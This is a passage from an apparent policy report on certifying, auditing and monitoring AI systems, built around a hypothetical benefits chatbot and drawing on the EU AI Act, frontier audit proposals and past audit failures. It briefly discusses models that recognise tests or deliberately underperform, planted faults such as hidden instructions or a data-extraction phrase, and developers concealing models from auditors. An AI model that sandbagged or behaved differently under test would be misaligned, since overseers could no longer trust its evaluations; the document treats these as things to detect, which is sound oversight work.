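Monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, and finds rare harm slowly. Suppose experts read 500 randomly chosen conversations a week, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. If the chatbot starts giving harmful advice in 1 of every 100 conversations, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case in the first week. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the agency's limit, the chance is only 39%. Even if experts judged every conversation, collecting the 29,956 clean conversations required for the original claim would take about eight weeks. Monitoring can therefore catch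 a serious decline quickly, but it cannot replace the test before release.

Privacy limits what the assessor can see. Claimants tell the chatbot about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would stop using it if they thought a private company read their messages. Removing names and addresses helps, but an expert may need a claimant's age, disability and family situation to judge the advice, and together these details can identify someone in a small town. A reasonable compromise is for the agency's own staff to judge the conversations and give the assessor the totals. The assessor would check how the staff chose the sample and whether they caught known errors, and would see a few full conversations under strict conditions or with the claimants' consent.

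Records of conversations also omit what happened next. The agency could randomly select people who received a discouraging reply and offer to have a caseworker check whether they qualify. This would reach some claimants who would otherwise have given up.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction between changes that leave an assessment valid and changes that require a new one. A system counts as new, and needs a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters its intended purpose.

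The exception for planned changes is useful. For example, the provider of a European benefits chatbot could describe in advance how it will update income limits each year and test the result. Planning for a language model that does not exist yet would be much harder.

The Act leaves some doubt about when a change requires a new assessment. Its definition covers a change that affects compliance, while its preamble refers to a change that "may affect" it. Under the definition, a provider might install a new model, run its own tests and conclude that nothing relevant had changed. The preamble suggests that a new model could require a new assessment before anyone knows its effect. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does its own assessment, so it would be the first to decide whether its change was substantial.

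*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines when a changed system is still the same one. In one example, a hospital uses triage software during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The software's provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness to older patients and changes how the software explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

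According to Ferrario, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper working, and the level at which it meets them. He finds that the Act covers the first two through its rules on intended purpose and compliance. For the third, it refers to measures such as accuracy but gives no precise method for combining them into an overall level. By his test, the triage software has probably become a new system unless its provider planned for these changes.

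The requirement that a system stay at the same level is too strict for certification if taken literally, because a chatbot that halved its error rate would count as a different system. A fixed limit for each claim works better. An updated chatbot can then keep its certificate if new tests show that it still meets every limit.

Ferrario's main criticism is that, for systems with listed uses, the AI Act has no test of whether two systems that exist at the same time are equivalent. The provider might sell the benefits chatbot to a second agency under another name, with a different rulebook. If the first agency discovers that the chatbot misleads widows, someone must decide whether the second agency has the same problem. EU medical-device law does have an equivalence test, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from a similar device. Ferrario proposes applying his three conditions to both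 AI systems. His contribution is conceptual, and he does not offer regulators a validated procedure.

### Evidence with an expiry date

R-BED, the evaluation method described earlier, has the most detailed rules for keeping an AI authorisation current. It requires every authorisation to name the person who granted it, the date it expires and the events that would end it sooner. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days where the possible harm is serious and the safeguards or evidence are weak, and 180 or 365 days for lower-priority risks. An authorisation can never outlast the evidence it depends on.

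Each piece of evidence carries a list of the exact components that the assessor tested, including the model, prompt, tools and data. The assessor also states how strongly the evidence depends on each one. When a component changes, the effect follows from a table:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A person reviews it | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
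| Relevant | No effect | A person reviews it | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | A person reviews it |

Suppose the developer replaces the benefits chatbot's model, which is a major change. The count of wrong answers depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid, and the claim it supported is unresolved until there is a new test. The change is also relevant to the trial in which caseworkers looked for the chatbot's errors. A new model may make different mistakes, so the assessor must repeat the trial by a deadline. The check that only two employees can edit the instructions remains valid because it does not depend on the model. The agency pays to renew only the evidence that the change weakened.

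Events in real use can also trigger action. Under Srivastava's suggested rules, the system is stopped pending review if serious harm occurs. If a safeguard fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, or the system is stopped if no other safeguard would prevent the harm. Repeated near misses require repairs.

The method relies on someone declaring the right dependencies. In Srivastava's refund example, a major model change invalidates the evidence for the server's refund limit, even though that limit is not supposed to depend on the model. A different assessor might reasonably have kept that evidence. Srivastava says he chose the declarations to reproduce a table he had already published, so the example cannot show whether independent assessors would agree on them.

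Srivastava's rules also do not cover small changes that add up. A provider could edit the system prompt 40 times, calling each edit a patch, and end up with very different instructions without triggering a retest. He advises organisations to set their own limit on the total change. A scheme could enforce such a limit by comparing every new version with the one the assessor tested, rather than with the previous one.

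Like the rest of R-BED, these rules have not been tested on a real system. Srivastava's script reproduces the numbers in his example, but his public software package omits the register that tracks expiry and changes. He lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost, and reports that none of the studies has begun. The 90-day limit and the table of changes are his own suggested defaults, so an agency that adopted them would have to test whether they catch harmful changes in time.

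## Who is competent to assess an AI system, and what must they be allowed to see?

Testing the benefits chatbot, and retesting it after each change, takes at least four kinds of skill. A specialist in model evaluation has to design the sample of conversations, test the grader and notice when the model treats a question as a test. A security tester has to try to extract other claimants' data. An expert in benefits law has to decide which answers are wrong. Someone experienced in assurance has to keep records that another assessor could follow, and stop the team from concluding more than its evidence supports.

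A team that lacks one of these skills can be confident in a worthless result. Engineers who don't know about the exception for disabled claimants will mark some harmful answers as correct, and a larger sample won't fix that error. Benefits lawyers will recognise those answers, but may not think to ask whether the provider trained the model on similar questions.

### Why few organisations have every skill

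In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees knew about outside assessment of AI, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. They broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply these skills and how much of each an assessor needs. Their accounts of the work differed so much that the researchers found no coherent set of activities behind the term "AI assurance".

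Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements in a field, but not how common each opinion is. Some interviewees also had an interest in the outcome, since people from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to lead standards writing.

Experience with one kind of AI may be of limited use with another. One interviewee judged the methods for evaluating AI agents to be "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, says few people are both good at drawing out a model's abilities and deeply knowledgeable about a field such as biology.

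AI assessment firms train their auditors themselves because few courses are of practical use and the relevant ones are expensive, according to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Smaller firms in particular struggle to attract and keep qualified staff. DSIT worked with the Alan Turing Institute to study what AI auditors need to know.

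The interviewees in *Going pro?* generally preferred a team of specialists to a few generalists, but a small firm may not be able to afford one. Several organisations can share the work instead. A firm that evaluates models could lead the assessment of the benefits chatbot, hire a penetration-testing company and pay retired caseworkers to judge the answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend this arrangement for audits of the most advanced AI developers, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole. Without a lead, the evaluators and the caseworkers might each assume that someone else had checked the Spanish answers.

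### Credentials for people, organisations or methods

A buyer who cannot judge an assessor's skills needs a credential to rely on. DSIT considered giving credentials to individuals, assessment firms or the methods they use.

An individual can earn a certificate by completing a course, or join a professional register by showing that their skills and experience meet a standard. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, one practitioner describes being able to gain certification as an ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor. But that credential concerns management systems, so it would not show that its holder can test a chatbot. DSIT found the quality of existing certificates hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. A personal credential also can't guarantee good working conditions, since a well-qualified assessor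 may work for a firm that allows two days for a job that needs ten.

Accreditation of the whole firm can cover its procedures and impartiality as well as its staff. However, an accreditor needs a standard to assess the firm against, and DSIT considered the available standards too few and too narrow. The accreditor also needs its own expertise. UKAS prepared to accredit certifiers of AI management systems by forming a technical advisory committee and contracting specialists.

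The third possibility is to certify a method, such as a procedure for measuring bias, so that different firms' results are easier to compare. DSIT points to a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't take part because of the cost. Slow approval is a problem for AI because developers may have trained their models on a set of test questions before anyone approves the set. DSIT also worries that certifying methods now would suggest a consensus that does not exist.

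DSIT chose to begin with individuals, which is a reasonable first step because skills such as statistics and penetration testing will remain useful when particular AI tests go out of date. But the benefits agency will hire a firm, so it would still need to know whether that firm has the right mix of people. FedRAMP combines accreditation of firms with qualifications for their staff, and Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Under their proposal, individuals would earn a basic credential and add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, and firms could gain accreditation partly because they employ such staff. Groves and colleagues also recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. California's planned registry of auditors will be less useful to buyers because registration involves no test of ability.

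### What followed the UK roadmap

In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. It promised a consortium to build the profession, a skills framework, a study of the information assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund. The roadmap did not cover the certification of AI products, so it could produce better assessors for the benefits chatbot but no certificate for it.

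The government announced the consortium in June 2026. BCS, the British professional body for IT, leads it, and its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium is to produce in its first year, including the skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for access to information.

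All three were under way by the time of a review meeting planned for 28 September 2026, according to *One year on* (2026), the announcement by the trade association techUK. The National Physical Laboratory had also launched a Centre for AI Measurement. But the field still had no agreed framework of skills and no professional body to uphold standards. DSIT had expected the innovation fund to open in spring 2026, but the meeting's agenda still listed it as about to take applications. A year after the roadmap, Britain had brought together the people who would design a credential for assessors, but there was not yet one that buyers could ask for.

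### Testing assessors with planted faults

FedRAMP's assessors have to find known faults in a practice network. An accreditor could test AI assessors the same way by planting faults in copies of the benefits chatbot and giving the copies to a firm to assess.

| Planted fault | What the firm must do to find it |
|---|---|
| Last year's income limit in the rulebook | Compare answers with the current rules |
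| A hidden instruction to discourage part-time workers | Vary one detail of a claimant's circumstances at a time |
| A model trained to misapply the rule for widows | Write realistic cases and know the law |
| A phrase that makes the chatbot reveal someone else's data | Attack the system |
| A grader whose failing scores never reach the final report | Trace results from the conversation to the verdict |
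| A test report that predates the current model | Compare dates and versions in the records |

The accreditor should include some copies without planted faults. Otherwise a firm could score well by reporting every oddity as a fault, and in real work its clients would waste money on unnecessary repairs. The score should therefore count both missed faults and false alarms.

A short test can exclude only the worst firms. If the accreditor plants five faults, a firm with an even chance of finding each one will find them all only about 3% of the time, but a firm that finds 80% of faults will find them all about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a firm finds at least 80% of such faults, the accreditor would need to plant 14 and the firm would have to find them all. Even a firm that finds 95% of faults would fail that test about half the time, so a fair test would need more faults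 and allow some misses.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because examiners tend to plant faults they can imagine. Copying faults from real incidents would help, but the accreditor would have to change them often because candidates talk to each other. Assessors may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the accreditor could have an ordinary client submit the faulty chatbot. The firm would then give it no more time or staff than it gives other clients.

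Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could also check quality by measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, or by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Agreement alone proves little, because two firms with the same training may miss the same faults. But a repeat audit can give a rough idea of how many faults both firms missed. Suppose one firm finds 12 faults in the chatbot and a second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The second firm found half of the faults that the first did. If it found about half of all faults, there are about 20 in total. The two firms found 16 between them, so they both missed about four. This estimate assumes that the firms worked independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than others, the true number will probably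 be higher.

### What each kind of access can establish

Even a skilled assessor depends on what the provider and developer let them see. With black-box access, an assessor can only send questions to the system and read the answers. White-box access lets them examine everything, including the model's weights, and grey-box access is in between. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of the most advanced AI had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

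An assessor can estimate how often the benefits chatbot gives harmful advice by testing it through the same public interface that claimants use. This is enough to assess the agency's main claim, if the assessor can confirm that claimants will use the same version. Such testing cannot show whether the chatbot is accurate because the model is good or because a filter catches most of its mistakes.

The assessor needs to test the system with and without its filter to see how often the model drafts a wrong reply and how many wrong replies the filter stops. Developers of advanced models can also supply a version with little or no training to refuse dangerous requests. If the ordinary model declines to explain how to attack a computer network, the assessor cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. Testing the less restricted version provides evidence of what the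 model could do if its safeguards failed.

Internal documents can support a claim that the company followed its own procedures. They may also show that a published score was the best of six attempts, which makes it much less impressive. But documents only describe what a company planned or recorded, so the assessor should also interview staff. An engineer may explain, for example, that nobody has done the planned weekly review of sampled conversations since March. Employees can be mistaken or afraid to speak, so their accounts are most useful when the assessor can compare them with logs.

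Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on close copies of the test questions. Records of the developer's computing use can help reveal models it did not mention.

Access to the weights lets an assessor examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises tests or deliberately performs badly. The assessor can also train a copy further to see whether an ability the model seemed to lack soon appears. Such access supports stronger claims about hidden behaviour but does not prove them, because methods for interpreting internal activity are still unreliable.

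The provider can show an assessor the benefits chatbot's instructions, filters, rulebook and conversation logs. The developer of the underlying model holds the weights and training records, and may refuse to share them with a small customer's assessor. For a claim about eligibility advice, though, real conversations and an up-to-date rulebook would help the assessor more than the weights would.

### Audits of the most advanced developers

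*Frontier AI Auditing* concerns the developers themselves. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and deals mainly with systems whose weights are not public. Its 48 contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, organisations that already test or certify AI and could gain work from its proposals. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

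The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, an auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can give a misleading picture of the rest. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more powerful internal model with fewer restrictions. Thieves might also copy a model's weights from a poorly protected server and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

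The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safeguards on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal information and key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
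| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs and data; computing records; safety cases; past incidents; staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; continuous monitoring; any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
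| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all computing equipment; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system and relies heavily on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could find obvious dangers and large gaps between policy and documents, but could not find a model the company had kept secret. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

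An AAL-2 auditor gathers most of the evidence directly, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, checking whether it followed its rules for releasing a model, and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. Such an audit could expose careless work or cherry-picked results. The auditor must still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they did not sample resemble those they did.

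An audit at AAL-3 would detect most attempts at concealment. For example, if the auditor can account for nearly all of a company's computing power, the company cannot easily hide a large training run. A sophisticated deception could still succeed if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment. At this level, someone other than the company would also have to pay the auditor.

At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. They would rely on unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware that produces signed records of its own activity. This level draws on arms control and could be used, for example, to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

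Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates in the table depend on investment, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates highly uncertain, so neither is a firm basis for a legal deadline.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. A buyer could easily mistake a higher level for a better grade, as with FedRAMP's classes. The benefits agency would learn little about its chatbot from any of these audits, because the proposal does not cover companies that only build on someone else's model. However, the paper argues that an audit of such a company is fully credible only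 if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### The developers' account

The Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do, or might do, when they bring in outsiders. It groups the work by purpose instead of by level of confidence.

Outsiders can confirm a developer's assessment by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking the reasoning that leads from results to a decision. To repeat a test, they may need a nearly identical model, the exact questions and the scoring rules. They can also use their own methods to check whether the developer's conclusion is robust, which may require a version of the model with less safety training. To attack the safeguards, they need a version with those safeguards in place. They can also supplement the developer's staff, for example by designing a biology test for the company to use. An expert who does this may be very useful but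 would not be independent when judging that test.

The Forum acknowledges that repeating a test can be expensive, and that the answers may still vary because of randomness in the model. It also acknowledges that reviewers who only read documents learn how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works under pressure. This supports the argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* for access to systems and staff as well as documents.

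The two accounts differ most over who decides how much an assessor sees. The Forum lets the developer decide the timing and depth of an assessment and recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want access to match the risk and the level of assurance, and want auditors to be free to widen their enquiries when they find something unexpected. The Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent employees can sometimes carry out open-ended assessments, whereas Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal team can never provide enough independence on its own.

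Limiting access to "the minimum necessary" is sensible once the assessor and the developer have agreed on the claim. Checking whether a company held a meeting, for example, doesn't require access to the model's weights. But a developer that alone decides what is necessary can prevent an assessor from finding problems the assessor doesn't yet know about. A scheme should therefore list in advance the access that each kind of claim requires, and let the assessor ask for more. Brundage and colleagues propose that if the developer refuses without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

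### Secrecy, security, cost and immature standards

Developers have secrets to protect, because a rival could learn a great deal from training data or a list of failed experiments, and one assessor may work for several rivals. Assessors can read such material on the company's premises, as the Illinois law allows. The company can also divide it among people who each see only part. Companies considering a merger already use such arrangements. But if one person sees the incident reports and another sees the training records, neither may notice that they describe the same fault, so the lead assessor must see enough of both to spot the connection.

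Disclosure can also vary by audience. Under the proposal, the company's board would receive the full report and the public would receive a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This protects the company's secrets without letting it misrepresent the auditor's findings.

The security objection is stronger, because each assessor who holds a copy of a model gives thieves another target, and the theft of a version without safeguards would be especially dangerous. Working with the model inside the developer's secure environment is safer, but that environment should also prevent the developer from seeing the test questions. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Cryptographic proofs could one day let a company prove a particular fact about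 its model without revealing anything else, but they are still too slow for large systems and work only for questions specified in advance.

Cost is a weak objection for a large developer. Even $600,000 is about 0.12% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois audit rule covers. The same bill could eliminate a small provider's profit on a benefits chatbot. A small provider needs a narrower assessment, and customers who use the same version for similar purposes could share the cost.

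Premature standards are a more serious danger. Several of Groves and colleagues' interviewees criticised New York City's law on hiring tools because it requires one measure of bias and ignores whether a tool is accurate. Some still welcomed the law as a start, while others feared that poor standards would make assessment a formality. Interviewees also worried about vague standards, and one auditor complained that a company could satisfy parts of ISO/IEC 42001 with "the littlest amount" of work or with an enormous amount.

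Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. The assessor would record the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. This is better than waiting for perfect tests or making today's tests compulsory for years. Some rules can be standardised now, such as the duty to disclose what access the assessor had. A certificate for the benefits chatbot could state that the assessor examined the instructions, filters and conversation logs, but not the model's weights or training data.

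## Can assessors paid by the developer be trusted?

An assessor with the right skills and full access may still have reasons to go easy on a client. The provider of the benefits chatbot chooses and pays the assessor, while the claimants whom the report would protect pay nothing. Suppose the assessor charges $50,000 a year and hopes to keep the client for five years. A critical first report could cost the assessor $200,000 in later fees. The provider can also narrow the assessment's scope, for example to English questions about income limits, and replace a firm that insists on a wider one.

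The White House accord does little about this, because it calls for outside assessment without defining independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. She runs the audit firm Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. Her criticism is still correct, but her remedies would let the developer choose and pay its assessor, and similar safeguards have failed elsewhere.

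Assessors also have a reason to be strict, since a firm known for worthless certificates should eventually lose its customers, though evidence from other fields suggests this can take a long time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

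*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements a proper audit requires.

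The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of these auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system.

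| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Difference between the shares of all pollution readings that auditors and colleges found within the limits | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the change.

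The plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research centre, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. Honest reports apparently changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected the regulator to act on them.

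Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure what each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

AI assessment has the same commercial arrangement as the old system, but its results are harder to check. A college could check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but a second assessor of the benefits chatbot might disagree with the first about what counts as harmful advice. This makes leniency harder to detect, so the incentive problem could be worse for AI. Credit rating also depends on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies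 and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Website trust seals

The plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit, but most AI certification is voluntary. Making certification voluntary affects who applies, as a study of website certification illustrates. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' own assessments of their practices.

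*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compares sites with and without TRUSTe's seal among about half a million popular sites. It uses test results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

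A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For TRUSTe, the left side was about 0.17% and the right side about 0.38%. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most likely to apply. If a seal is easy to get, a site that needs to look honest has more reason to buy one than a site people already trust.

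Reputation did not correct the problem quickly. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had decided that none of the 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Edelman estimates that the share of untrustworthy members rose from zero of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although he had to judge past members by their later conduct. Companies could keep profiting from the seal as long as some visitors trusted it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, settled a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015).

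A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, but the numbers were too small to establish that its sites were safer than average. BBBOnLine had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to make changes first. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, not junk mail or spyware, so SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had not promised. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him an interest in the value of its data. These objections weaken the claim that TRUSTe ignored its own rules, but they do less to defend the seal as a guide for visitors, who probably did not know how little it covered.

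The closest AI equivalent is a voluntary certificate based largely on a company's own answers. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is more demanding, and a government agency can read a report more carefully than an online shopper can. But if an agency accepts any AI certificate, weak providers have a reason to look for the one that is easiest to get.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, used industrial-grade silicone in its breast implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants, which left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its products under EU law, and TÜV certified that the implants met the rules.

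TÜV maintains that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). A patient who heard that an independent body had certified her implants would probably have assumed that it had checked them. An assessor who audits a chatbot provider's procedures without testing the chatbot could cause the same misunderstanding.

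The case is weaker evidence about fees, because a manufacturer determined to deceive can fool an honest assessor, and the certificate alone does not show whether TÜV was lenient in order to keep a client. The case is still directly relevant to AI, because the EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some high-risk systems. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical-device rules.

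### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's law on hiring software provides the most direct evidence about AI. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

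For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers and found 18. Some of the other 373 may not have used tools the law covers, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. A tool is covered if, for example, its score counts for more than any other factor in a decision, so two employers can use the same software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit.

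*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits, found by November 2024 after hundreds of hours of searching. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Most of the audits reported no ratio below 0.8. But many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and the researchers calculated that the missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8. Some audits used test data instead of an employer's own records.

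Selective publication could also explain the good results. An employer can commission an audit and keep it private if it dislikes the outcome, and outsiders cannot tell that employer from one that never needed an audit.

Neither team repeated the audits independently, so their work, unlike the Gujarat experiment, cannot show how often auditors favoured their clients. It does suggest that an honest auditor is of little use if the client controls the scope and decides what to publish. Certifying the benefits chatbot would require much more judgement than calculating an impact ratio, so the client would have even more opportunity to choose a flattering test.

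### Remedies and their costs

**Random assignment** prevents a provider from shopping for a lenient assessor. If one of five accredited firms is lenient, a provider that can choose will hire it every time, but a random draw will select it only one time in five. The draw should include only firms with the necessary skills. For the benefits chatbot, that might leave two or three firms, and the one selected would first have to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this initial work is expensive. That saves money but gives the assessor and the client time to become close.

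**Pooled fees** stop an assessor's payment from depending on a favourable report. Each provider pays into a fund, and the scheme owner pays the assessor a fixed amount from it. That amount is harder to set for AI systems than for textile plants, which are similar to one another. If it is too low, assessors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat, and if it is too high, small providers will pay for work they do not need. Assessors must also be assigned at random, because a provider that chooses its assessor can reward leniency with next year's contract.

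Repeat checks by a second assessor make it riskier to submit a false report. Suppose a second team of experts rereads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from the benefits chatbot's test, which would take about 150 hours. If the chatbot gives harmful advice once in 10,000 conversations, the sample has only a 26% chance of including a case. The second team could find nothing wrong with a careless first assessment. The scheme owner would learn more by planting known harmful answers in the first assessor's material.

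Having a second assessor repeat the whole test would not settle whether the first can be trusted, because a good chatbot can pass one strict test and fail the next by chance. The scheme owner should instead compare the two assessors' methods and their judgements of the same answers, and should not punish an assessor just because the second result differs.

Bonuses for accuracy also require a standard for judging the assessors. In Gujarat, the colleges' readings provided one for the auditors. An AI scheme could pay assessors for judging planted answers correctly, but paying them for every fault they find would encourage them to report trivial ones.

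**Cooling-off periods** keep people from assessing their own recent work or softening a report in the hope of a job. FedRAMP, for example, requires two years between advising on a service and assessing it. A similar rule could stop an assessor's staff from joining a client soon after an assessment. These rules are easy to write, but they exclude some of the few people who understand both advanced models and assessment. The developer also still pays the assessor. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not stop false reports, because the next auditor wanted the plant's business too.

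**Publishing adverse findings** would stop a provider from hiding a failed assessment and showing buyers only a later pass. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive, because employers in New York posted their audits in different places and sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. A registry for AI certificates should also record assessments that the provider cancelled. Publication can expose security weaknesses, so a scheme may need to withhold some details until the provider has fixed the weaknesses. Publication can also give companies a reason not to look for problems. Wright and colleagues note that an employer in New York faces at most $547,500 a year in city fines for not complying, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more.

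**Liability** makes an assessor pay for some of the harm its carelessness causes. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certificates at all.

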